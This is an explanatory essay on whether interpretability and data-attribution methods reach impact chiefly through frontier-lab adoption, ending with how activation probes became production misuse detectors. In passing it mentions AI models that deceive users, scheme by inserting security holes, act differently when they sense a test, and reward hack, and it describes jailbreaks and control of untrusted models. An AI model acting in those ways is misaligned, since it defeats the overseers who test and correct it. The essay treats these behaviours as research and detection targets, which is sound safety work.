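# Frontier-lab adoption as a route to impact for interpretability and data attribution

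## The techniques, the actors and the routes to impact

Interpretability and data attribution are two families of methods for finding out why an AI model behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers study the computation inside the model. Attribution researchers trace a behaviour back to the examples the model learned it from. People in both fields often hope to make very capable AI less dangerous, for instance by catching a model that deceives its users. The strongest models come from a handful of companies called frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but many of the people who invent new methods work elsewhere.

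Suppose a university researcher has a new way to detect deception from a model's internals. The researcher could publish it and move on to the next project, build a free tool around it, start a company to sell it, give it to the auditors who test models, or spend a year getting one lab to use it. There is rarely time for all of these, and the choice depends a good deal on how much a method can achieve if no frontier lab ever uses it.

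### What the two kinds of method find out

A language model is a very large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes them as the strength of the connections between digital neurons. The developer starts with a huge collection of text, the training data, and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Later stages of training use example conversations and rewards for good answers. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with every prompt.

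Interpretability is the attempt to work out what these numbers do, since none of them is labelled. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives an example from Anthropic, the company he runs. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model answers "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might first identify the state as Texas. Anthropic's researchers found that a pattern of activations for Dallas triggers a pattern for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin, so the model does take the intermediate step, at least for this question. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken such a pattern and see how the output changes, so they can use interpretability to change a model as well as to understand it.

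Researchers use data attribution to try to identify which training examples are responsible for the same answer. For example, they might want to know whether the model would still answer "Austin" if the developer had left out a certain atlas, or ten thousand web pages about Texas.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a minor behaviour to training. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and a search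 of the examples used to train a later model, GPT-5.5, found many more mentions of goblins.

OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs and searching for words, without a formal attribution method, and part of the cause was a reward rather than any training example. A word search works only when the behaviour involves a particular word, which a tendency to flatter users does not. Formal methods instead score every training example by how much it contributed to a given output, which is how *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines the task.

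### What each method needs

Reading activations requires running the model with access to its weights. Customers who use a model through an app or API send and receive text, while the activations stay on the company's servers. Outsiders can therefore do this kind of work only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or on closed models whose developers give them access.

Attribution requires the training data as well. According to Zhang and colleagues, the full requirements are the trained model, its architecture and settings, the training procedure, the dataset and enough computing power. Developers have all of these, but the paper's "external attributors", such as a publisher that wants to know what its articles contributed to a model, usually do not.

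The paper's experiments show that outsiders can partly make up for not having the model itself. If they know its general architecture, they can train a stand-in on the same data and compute the scores on that. These scores came close to the real ones even when the stand-in was a different size. They did not match when the stand-in had the wrong architecture, even when the outsider could query the real model and train the stand-in to imitate it.

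All of this assumed that the outsider had the complete training dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the task largely cannot be done without it, since there are no examples to score. They defend the assumption partly by citing laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to publish detailed summaries of their training data. But a summary does not contain the individual examples, so the assumption seems optimistic for frontier models.

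Open models therefore need to be divided into two kinds, open-weight and fully open. The developer of an open-weight model releases the parameters but may keep the training data secret. Outsiders can then do interpretability work but not data attribution, though someone who trains the model further on their own data can still attribute behaviour to that data. A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2, a research institute, releases its Olmo models this way. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, an interpretability company, had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes, using the open data and code from the later stages of training.

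Users also noticed the goblins, but only OpenAI had the rewards and training data needed to find out where they came from.

### The routes

The most direct route is for a frontier lab to use the method on its own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case at Google DeepMind. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and flags one property, in this case a user's attempt to misuse the model. The researchers found that existing probes performed poorly on long inputs, and designed new ones that handle them. Someone inside the company has to care about problems like this, because they determine whether a method works on real traffic.

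Open publication requires less of everyone. A researcher publishes a method, and any lab can adopt or ignore it. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that the outside research that had helped the company most was probably the nonprofit Redwood Research's work on AI control, meaning ways to get useful work safely out of a model that may not be trustworthy. Control is a different field from interpretability, but the example shows that a lab's safety staff read outside papers and sometimes change their thinking because of them.

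A researcher can also build tools for other researchers. One scholar from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, co-founded Decode Research to build tools for interpretability research. Such tools reduce risk only through what their users discover, and those discoveries need their own route to impact.

Products reach a different group, firms that run open-weight models on their own servers. These firms have the weights, so they can buy interpretability much as they buy other software. Goodfire sells a product called Silico alongside its research, which includes *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), on probes that detect when a model cheats on its task. There is some reason to expect demand. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of the business. He also wants Anthropic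 to use interpretability to win customers in such industries, so startups may have to compete with a frontier lab.

Independent assessors, governments and courts could use the methods to check on developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, including Goodfire, that will examine its models and systems from within. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get model checkpoints, source code and training data. This covers most of what attribution requires. Use by courts is further off. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses liability and copyright as areas where interpretability might one day help, but reports no cases.

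Findings from any source can also serve as evidence for policy. Amodei argues that the opacity of models makes it hard to find definitive proof of serious risks, and so hard to rally support for addressing them. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes a case in which a model inserts a security hole into important code and nobody can tell whether it was scheming or confused. Scheming would call for drastic action, and the people who have to approve that action will want strong evidence, which a study of the model's internals might supply. The same evidence could persuade legislators who have no access to the model.

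The last route is to train researchers, whom labs may later hire and who bring the methods they have learned. MATS counts 446 fellows over four years, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among others, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has mentored about 50 people. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, thought that seven of them were doing important work at frontier companies and several more held important government or regulatory roles. These figures are weak evidence of what the training itself achieved, since people who apply for such programmes already want to work in the field and some of them would have got there anyway.

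### Levels of adoption

"A lab uses it" can mean very different things, and it helps to separate four levels.

Research use means that a developer's staff apply the technique to learn something, with no product depending on the result. Papers usually document this kind of use well. Much of interpretability has stayed at this level, and as of January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues saw few of its tools in real use.

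Assessment use means the technique is part of the tests a developer runs on a model before release. Developers often publish these tests in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. One problem is that a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Google DeepMind's team cites work in which researchers changed the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested.

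Production use means the technique helps train the model or runs alongside it while it serves users. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. This level is harder to reach than the other two because the method must add little overhead and not break anything else. Use in training is harder still. Google DeepMind's team expects that a company would adopt a method that uses a model's internals during training only after it had shown significant success, because it would require large changes to the standard training software.

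The fourth level is an effect on a decision, meaning the developer does something it would not have done without the finding. OpenAI's investigation into why its models brought up goblins reached this level. The company, which had already retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so for that model they instead added an instruction in the company's coding product not to bring up goblins.

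These levels are not strictly ordered. The goblin investigation changed several decisions with methods no more advanced than counting and comparing, while a sophisticated technique can appear in every system card without ever affecting a release. Effects on decisions are also the hardest to see from outside, because companies publish their tests more readily than the reasons for their decisions.

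### Counterfactual impact and the meaning of "main"

Counterfactual impact is the difference an effort makes compared with what would have happened without it. Even a clear effect on a decision doesn't establish this difference. For example, Shah said Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its AI systems, so Redwood gets no credit for the monitoring. Shah credits Redwood with a way to evaluate how well monitoring works, and in particular with the distinction between models that developers can trust and models that they cannot.

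Often, an outside researcher only speeds up a lab's use of a method. If the lab's own team would have found the same method six months later, the lab gets to use it six months earlier, which may matter a lot if a new model comes out in between and very little otherwise. In other cases, the lab could have used a simpler method instead. Google DeepMind's team warns that using a model's internals in training has to beat the very strong alternative of getting better data. If better data would have fixed the problem just as well, even adoption at the highest level may have changed almost nothing.

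The routes also combine. Goodfire alone publishes research, sells a product, works with fully open models and serves as an assessor inside OpenAI. This makes credit hard to divide. Suppose a MATS fellow publishes a method, a former fellow at a lab reads the paper, and the lab puts the method into production. If the training programme, the paper and the lab's decision were all necessary, each has a counterfactual contribution equal to the whole impact, so their contributions add up to three times the total.

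Calling adoption by frontier labs the main route to impact is a claim about how much of the risk that interpretability and data attribution remove depends at some point on a frontier lab using the technique. A large share would not mean that every researcher should work with a lab, since an extra person may achieve more on a neglected route. The share includes risk removed when Google DeepMind's engineers use the technique in a paper, even if its author has never spoken to anyone at Google, but it excludes risk removed when a bank buys a product to check its own open-weight model.

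## The arguments for and against relying on developers

People who expect interpretability and data attribution to matter mainly through frontier labs usually rely on a short argument:

1. The greatest risks from AI come from the most capable models.
2. A few companies control those models.
3. A safeguard does nothing about a model's risks unless someone applies it to that model.
4. Therefore, most of the risk that a new method can remove depends on those companies using it.

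Control is clearly concentrated. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in the technical work of making AI systems safe. Shah was encouraging people to work at Google DeepMind, so the claim should be discounted somewhat. But Shah also explained why so much depends on insiders. To build Gemini, its main model, Google has to produce a single set of weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and running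 fast. A change that makes the model safer can break something unrelated, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, and someone has to check each one, which is slow.

Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind's safety team is much better placed than any outsider to get a technique into Gemini. The team knows what the people in charge of the model care about, including evaluations that aren't always public, and it can implement the technique itself.

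### What decides whether a lab uses a method

According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about effectiveness, side effects, running cost and implementation cost.

Effectiveness means that the technique solves something the company considers a problem. Shah's account of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse to do, shows how quickly a company's view can change. A few years ago, some researchers took the ease of jailbreaking as evidence that companies were bad at aligning their models. According to Shah, Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks, because its models were too weak for anyone there to worry about misuse. By December 2025 the models were stronger, and Shah said the company would definitely use research on how to defend against jailbreaks. The same paper on defences could have been useless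 to the company at first and valuable a few years later.

Side effects are the damage a technique does outside its intended purpose. Nanda's example is a monitor that intervenes when a user seems to be planning a cybercrime. It should almost never trigger on normal traffic, and Nanda says papers often don't check this. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests would interrupt 10,000 of every million.

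A technique that only adds some training data costs almost nothing to run, while one that has a second large model read every query costs a great deal. Shah also considers delay, and says a method is probably a nonstarter if it needs many extra steps after the model has written its answer and before the user sees it.

Nanda thinks people often forget how much work it takes to implement a technique. Anthropic once released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of recognisable features, to find the feature for the bridge, and had then turned it up. Nanda imagines a "Golden Rule Gemini", in which Google does the same with the feature for being ethical. The extra arithmetic would be a minuscule fraction of the computation needed to run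 the model. But engineers would have to insert it into a complex sequence of matrix multiplications optimised for something else. Other teams using the same code would each have to work out whether the change affects them, and some would resist it just because it might. A classifier that only reads the model's output text is much easier to add.

This is a problem particularly for interpretability, since its methods use the model's internals by definition, and developers will often choose a text classifier that works almost as well. Data attribution may be easier to adopt because its practical result is usually a change to a dataset. Shah lists datasets among the things that are fairly easy to try, as long as training on them doesn't make the model worse at something unrelated. Computing the attribution scores is the most demanding step, and it happens before anyone changes the product.

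Shah also wants outside researchers to offer either a solution or a way to measure a problem. His team is unlikely to use research that only improves understanding, unless it concerns a core problem. He asks outside researchers to try the simplest method first and to work hard at it. In academic papers, a fancy method often beats a simple one because the researchers spent little time getting the simple one to work.

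Even at a rich company, many changes that nobody minds, and that some people would welcome, will take a very long time or never happen unless a safety team makes them happen. Nanda used to think roughly that if a change would make money, someone was probably making it, and if it wouldn't, nobody would allow it, but now thinks this is "incredibly wrong". Financial markets have many people whose whole job is to find and exploit inefficiencies, but companies generally have nobody who looks across the whole organisation for improvements that everyone has missed, least of all for safety. Many machine learning engineers also prefer to fix today's problems rather than predicted ones.

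Nanda therefore advises outsiders to convince a lab's safety team that a method is worth the team's time. They don't need to convince Google to put it into Gemini, because the safety team can collect the evidence that the rest of the company will ask for. Nanda suggests talking to lab staff throughout a project, as Redwood Research and the evaluator METR do, and writing to someone who joined recently, because the heads of teams rarely have time to reply. It also helps to find colleagues who want the technique for other reasons. Once a company has built the infrastructure for a commercial use, adding a variant that matters for safety is much easier.

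All of this assumes that the company wants the most safety for the least sacrifice. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 essay by Buck Shlegeris, explains when that assumption holds. It holds for a developer that shares the researcher's worries and is short of time. It also holds when safety-minded employees bargain with management, since they can choose which measures to ask for. But a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or badly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them. A method's chances of adoption then depend on things like how easy it is to explain and whether an outsider can verify it. Shlegeris still thinks that a few people inside companies could matter a good deal by implementing techniques that require little sacrifice, but has become less keen on this plan and keener on pushing companies to make larger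 sacrifices.

### Whether labs would build it anyway

If a method makes models more useful, the lab has a commercial reason to develop it, so a researcher who spends a year getting it adopted may have changed very little.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined companies' incentives to do each kind of safety research. They found several for interpretability. Impressive work attracts technical staff, and systems are easier to improve when developers understand them. Some governments may also require companies to explain their models' decisions, and a lab that understands its models would have an advantage. On the other hand, most customers won't notice progress in interpretability, and a company might fear that progress would bring forward burdensome rules. Anthropic had produced most of the interpretability papers they counted,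 which they thought might reflect that company's history and values more than incentives in general.

Nanda accepts part of the objection. When something becomes a problem, a company will try to fix it, but it will be in a hurry and so will choose a proven method, usually more training data with examples of the right behaviour. Nanda expects this to fail for deception and wants other tools, including evaluations that use interpretability, to be ready by the time companies need them. The labs' safety policies help because they create deadlines before there is a disaster. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind had promised to have protections in place by the next threshold, so the warning gave people there a reason to care about them.

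This is a good reason to prepare early, but the preparation could happen inside the lab. Shah says that Google DeepMind has plenty of ideas and that the difficult part is implementing them. In the year or two before the interview, his team increasingly needed people who "want to do the obvious thing and land it". If that is typical, another outside method mostly adds to a long list of ideas waiting to be implemented, and an engineer who helps implement them could easily achieve more than the person who invented the method. Outside work should be most valuable on problems that the labs have neglected.

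### Research from outside the labs

Delaney and colleagues wanted to find those neglected problems so that funders could avoid duplicating the labs' work. They counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback, the use of people's judgements in training, and 24% were about interpretability. They found none on AI control, the field of the Redwood Research work that Shah singled out. The Redwood work is only one example, but it suggests outsiders can have a large effect where the labs have published little.

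The count is imprecise. IAPS, the institute that published it, first reported 61 papers because errors in its code left some out. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, readers pointed out more gaps. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that the count missed about half of the company's output in that field. A co-author of the report replied that this was a known limitation, because the search covered only papers with certain words in the title and papers linked from the companies' websites.

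Participants in the same discussion also debated whether most progress comes from outside the labs. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea thought the count was evidence that it does, since the labs produced so few of the papers published on these topics in that period. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called counting papers a poor method but agreed with the general idea. He thought that outside research in total looked competitive with the labs' research and had probably contributed more to safety. Lukas Finnveden asked whether he meant more safety progress, or only more safety progress relative to capabilities, on which labs do far more work. Greenblatt said he was counting only research intended for safety, weighted by its quality. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure that. Greenblatt also works for an outside organisation, just as Shah and Nanda work for a lab.

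A later and wider count, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers 9,439 papers published by five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of these, about one in eight, as work on safety or reliability. Neither count settles the matter, because neither records whether anyone used the results. Papers have also become a worse guide to what labs know. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A former OpenAI employee told the publication that the review process affected which projects people took on.

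A related objection to planning for adoption at all is that many important discoveries come from people who had no application in mind, and a researcher who only takes on projects that would pass Nanda's four tests will miss them. Transformer notes that university researchers formalised backpropagation and reinforcement learning, two basic techniques for training modern models, long before there was an AI industry. Shah's list of useful outside research includes a smaller example, a paper on "observational scaling laws" that set out to forecast how models would score on particular benchmarks. Shah took from it the idea of combining many benchmarks into one measure of AI progress, an area his team hadn't really been thinking about. He also says that research aimed only at understanding is good and that people should do it, as long as they don't expect a company to use it soon.

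This seems right, and it is a reason to do some research without a plan for adoption. It is a weaker reason to doubt that labs matter, because even an accidental discovery cannot protect people from a dangerous model until someone applies it to that model. It also affects where people should do the work. Jacob Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there used to be room for research without a commercial application, but that staying insulated from commercial pressure is probably harder now. Google DeepMind had also pulled back from some of its more ambitious interpretability work. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability suits universities fairly well, because researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models.

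### Uneven adoption

Working with labs could also make things worse, which is more worrying than the earlier objections that it may achieve little. Suppose a new safeguard is voluntary. A cautious lab adopts it, which takes computing power and staff time and slightly delays its next model, while a reckless lab ignores it. The reckless lab's stronger model attracts more investment and helps its staff build the next one, so the gap grows. After a few rounds, a successful piece of safety research has helped the reckless lab become the leading developer.

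*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that races affect people in this way. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved them forward faster, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants took more risks when they were behind. If companies behave similarly, a cautious lab that loses ground might become less cautious. That is far from certain, since a game between individuals leaves out the investors, regulators and reputations that constrain a company.

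Even universal adoption might not help. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a formal model of companies that trade safety against performance. A breakthrough lets them build an equally powerful system at lower risk or a more powerful system at the same risk, and competition pushes them towards the more powerful system. In some versions of the model, this cancels the entire safety gain. The group compares this to seatbelts, which can encourage people to take more risks, although most of the benefit of seatbelts usually remains.

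In the same model, companies do become safer if they have already reached the highest performance they can achieve, because they can't convert extra safety into a stronger AI system. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this limit. A small improvement may therefore do the most good at the labs least likely to adopt it, and the least good at labs that are already fairly cautious. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found a similar pattern when they modelled cheaper computing power for one competitor. Subsidising a developer much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improved safety, while subsidising one only somewhat more safety-conscious could often be harmful.

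How much this matters depends on how much the safeguard delays a release or weakens the model. A method that passes Nanda's tests is cheap to run and has few side effects, so it can't slow the cautious lab down by much. Some safeguards are also good for business. Nanda would like people at every lab to monitor their models' written reasoning for reward hacking, or cheating on a task. Customers don't want a model that cheats, and a lab that builds this monitoring has a basis for more serious safeguards later. This can work even at a company with little interest in safety, although Nanda thinks only certain people would be effective there, such as those who can work comfortably with colleagues they disagree with on important things.

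This reply strengthens the other objections. If a safeguard is profitable enough for a reckless lab to want it, labs are more likely to develop it without outside help. For expensive safeguards, the obvious way to get uniform adoption is to legally require every lab to use them.

### Faster capabilities

A profitable safety method may also speed up AI development. *When is AI safety research harmful?* notes that one can understand capability as people's ability to get what they want from a system. Safety research aims to make systems do what people want, so it increases capability in this sense almost by definition. A company may then release a still-unsafe system earlier than it otherwise would have, or release one it would have held back.

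The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed it as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more useful. Interpretability contributes less directly, by helping researchers understand a model well enough to design a better one. Data attribution seems more exposed to the objection, because a tool that finds the examples behind a bad behavior can also find those that teach a valuable skill.

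Nanda responds that safety work is probably bad if it doesn't make models at all more useful, because nobody has a plan for using it to get models to do what people want. Nanda makes an exception for evaluations, which help in a different way. Nanda judges work by whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general, and thinks work that advanced both a lot might be excellent.

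That test is sensible but difficult to apply. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that it is hard to tell the two kinds of research apart, and that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities. Gan models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means more months at each level in which something can go wrong. A method that speeds up development therefore has both advantages and disadvantages for safety, and the balance depends on how much useful safety knowledge people would have gained in the extra time.

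So the strength of the objection depends on the method. A company learns very little about building a stronger model from a probe that blocks dangerous requests. The main risk is that the probe makes the company confident enough to release a model it shouldn't. A method for choosing better training data could directly speed up development.

### Open-weight models

The argument for relying on labs also assumes that the strongest models stay in the hands of those who trained them, but open-weight models are not far behind. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had found an average gap of about four months since the start of the year. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to as much as nine months, because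 the United States has tightened access to chips and leading labs have made it harder to copy their models' abilities by training on their outputs.

The gap is larger for some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. But a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI also describes how GLM 5.3 produced working one-click attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

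A safeguard on a closed model therefore gives the world some months before a similar ability becomes available without the safeguard. Those months could be very useful, for instance for repairing vulnerable software, and for the most extreme risks, the first model with an ability may be the one that matters. But it would be a mistake to assume that the labs' share of the risk is permanent.

It is also unclear who should adopt safeguards for an open-weight model. A bank that runs the model may want tools to check its behavior, but a criminal will switch them off. The best time to add safeguards is before release, when the developer can still change the training data or the weights. Developers of open-weight models are more likely to learn about a method from a public paper or free software than from a researcher's personal contacts at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

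### An illustrative model

A simple calculation can show which of these disagreements matter most for a researcher who has to choose between working with a lab and releasing a method openly. For each type of user, let

impact = share of risk controlled × chance of adoption × risk reduction if used × counterfactual share

The counterfactual share is the part of the effect that would not have happened anyway. In an illustrative case, labs control 80% of the risk, others control 20%, and the method removes 5% of the risk wherever people use it.

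If a researcher who aims for adoption by the labs has a 0.2 chance of success, and the counterfactual share is 0.3 because the labs might well have built something similar, the impact is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or 0.24% of total risk.

With an open release, the chance that others adopt the method is 0.6, and their counterfactual share is 0.8. This removes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.48% of the total risk. Labs may also adopt the method on their own, with a chance of 0.1 and the same counterfactual share of 0.3 as before, which adds 0.12% for a total of 0.60%. Open release therefore removes much more risk, even though the labs control four-fifths of it.

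Now raise the chance of success with direct work at the labs from 0.2 to 0.5, and the labs' counterfactual share from 0.3 to 0.9. The order reverses:

| Assumptions | Strategy | Removed through labs | Removed through others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low adoption, low counterfactual share | Aim at labs | 0.24% | 0% | 0.24% |
| Low adoption, low counterfactual share | Open release | 0.12% | 0.48% | 0.60% |
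| High adoption, high counterfactual share | Aim at labs | 1.80% | 0% | 1.80% |
| High adoption, high counterfactual share | Open release | 0.36% | 0.48% | 0.84% |

Neither change reverses the order by itself. If only the chance of adoption rises to 0.5, the two strategies tie at 0.60%. If only the counterfactual share rises to 0.9, aiming at labs removes 0.72% and open release 0.84%. With a 0.2 chance of adoption, open release stays ahead even if the labs would never have developed the method themselves, because it gets half of that adoption without any effort and also benefits from everyone else's use. So a researcher should have a good reason to expect success, such as an interested safety team, before giving up an open release to work with one lab. Many researchers don't face this choice, because they can publish a method and also help a lab use it.

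The calculation's 0.6 chance of adoption by others is plausible for companies that want to check their own models but absurd for criminals. If misuse makes up most of the risk outside the labs, the figure for open release is much too high. The calculation also assumes that a method can't do harm. Accounting for uneven adoption or faster capabilities progress would lower the result and could make it negative.

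Of these quantities, case studies best inform the chance of adoption, because they can show whether a lab used a technique, at what level, and what it took to get there. They can also give some idea of the counterfactual share, for example when a lab's own staff were already working on the problem or when a simpler method did just as well. They are less informative about risk reduction, because a technique can catch a real problem without anyone knowing how much damage the problem would have caused. They cannot settle the labs' share of total risk, which depends on which dangers one expects and how closely open-weight models follow the labs' own. Documented cases will also make adoption look more likely than it is, because companies write about the techniques they use, while a method that a safety team briefly examined and dropped usually leaves no public trace.

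## How activation probes reached production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use activation probes to help decide, from their models' activations, whether a user is asking for something dangerous. The activation probe is one of the simplest tools in interpretability, and its basic version is a standard statistical method much older than language models.

### How a linear probe works

To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a developer might collect a few thousand prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, run them through a language model, and record the activations at one of the middle layers. Activations are the numbers a layer produces, several thousand for each token (a word or piece of a word).

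A linear probe has one weight for each number in that list. Its score for a token is

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. In other words, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds the constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. To fit the probe, a computer adjusts the weights and the constant until these estimates match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself doesn't change.

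For example, a probe that reads three activations might have weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of −0.5. If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, which the sigmoid converts to 0.73.

The developer also has to choose a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a score of 0.73 would not trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake is. For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare. They also weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as those on harmless questions about cybersecurity, where they considered an occasional mistake acceptable.

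Probes add very little computation because they reuse activations the model already computes to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. A probe that reads all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version, at 4,096 activations per layer, needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

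### Long and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest probe judges a whole prompt by averaging its scores over all the tokens, which works badly when the prompt is long. If harmful tokens score 5 and harmless ones −1, a prompt with 100 of each averages 2, which is clearly suspicious. But when the same 100 harmful tokens sit inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone.

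If the probe used the highest score in the prompt instead of the average, a long prompt would give it many more chances to make a mistake. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

Developers can also train the probe on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues tried this, training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in their chips' memory.

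Length is one example of a more general problem. A probe learns whatever pattern separates harmful from harmless text in its training data, and that pattern may not separate them in other data. For example, a probe trained only on single questions may do badly on conversations with many turns. A language model that reads the text usually performs better on unfamiliar inputs because it has learned from a much wider range of text.

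### From studying networks to detecting misuse

Linear probes began as a way to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio applied them to image classifiers and used them to diagnose a network with a badly designed shortcut between its layers. They thought it premature to use multilayer probes, because training can reliably find the best weights for a linear probe but not for a more complicated one. Google DeepMind later used more complicated probes and found that the results varied with the random seed used in training. Its researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

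Researchers later turned probes into monitors, and by 2025 they had published probes for detecting deception and high-stakes conversations. Cost also gave frontier labs a reason to be interested in probes. Some labs had started using a second language model to check what users asked the first one, and at Anthropic, checking Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs with Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

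In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a method that needed less compute. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about making biological weapons. For comparison, they trained separate language models of several sizes on the same task. They tested the classifiers partly on about 2,500 prompts that people had written while trying to break Anthropic's earlier safeguards.

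The probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than even the smallest separate model. A modified version kept a running score in which each new token counted for half, and used the highest value the score reached. It performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. The researchers also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, which performed slightly better than a separate model that would add about 25% to the computation.

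They also combined the two kinds of classifier into a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious prompts to one that uses more. With either the running-score probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and performed about as well.

These results had an important limitation, because the people who wrote the test prompts had been attacking a different system and had no access to the probes. Someone who can test prompts against a probe might find its weaknesses much more easily. Cunningham and colleagues said that the probes still needed to be tested in this way.

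### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in long inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they look a lot like legitimate security work and somewhat like ordinary programming. Their long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of public code, with a harmful request inserted in some of them.

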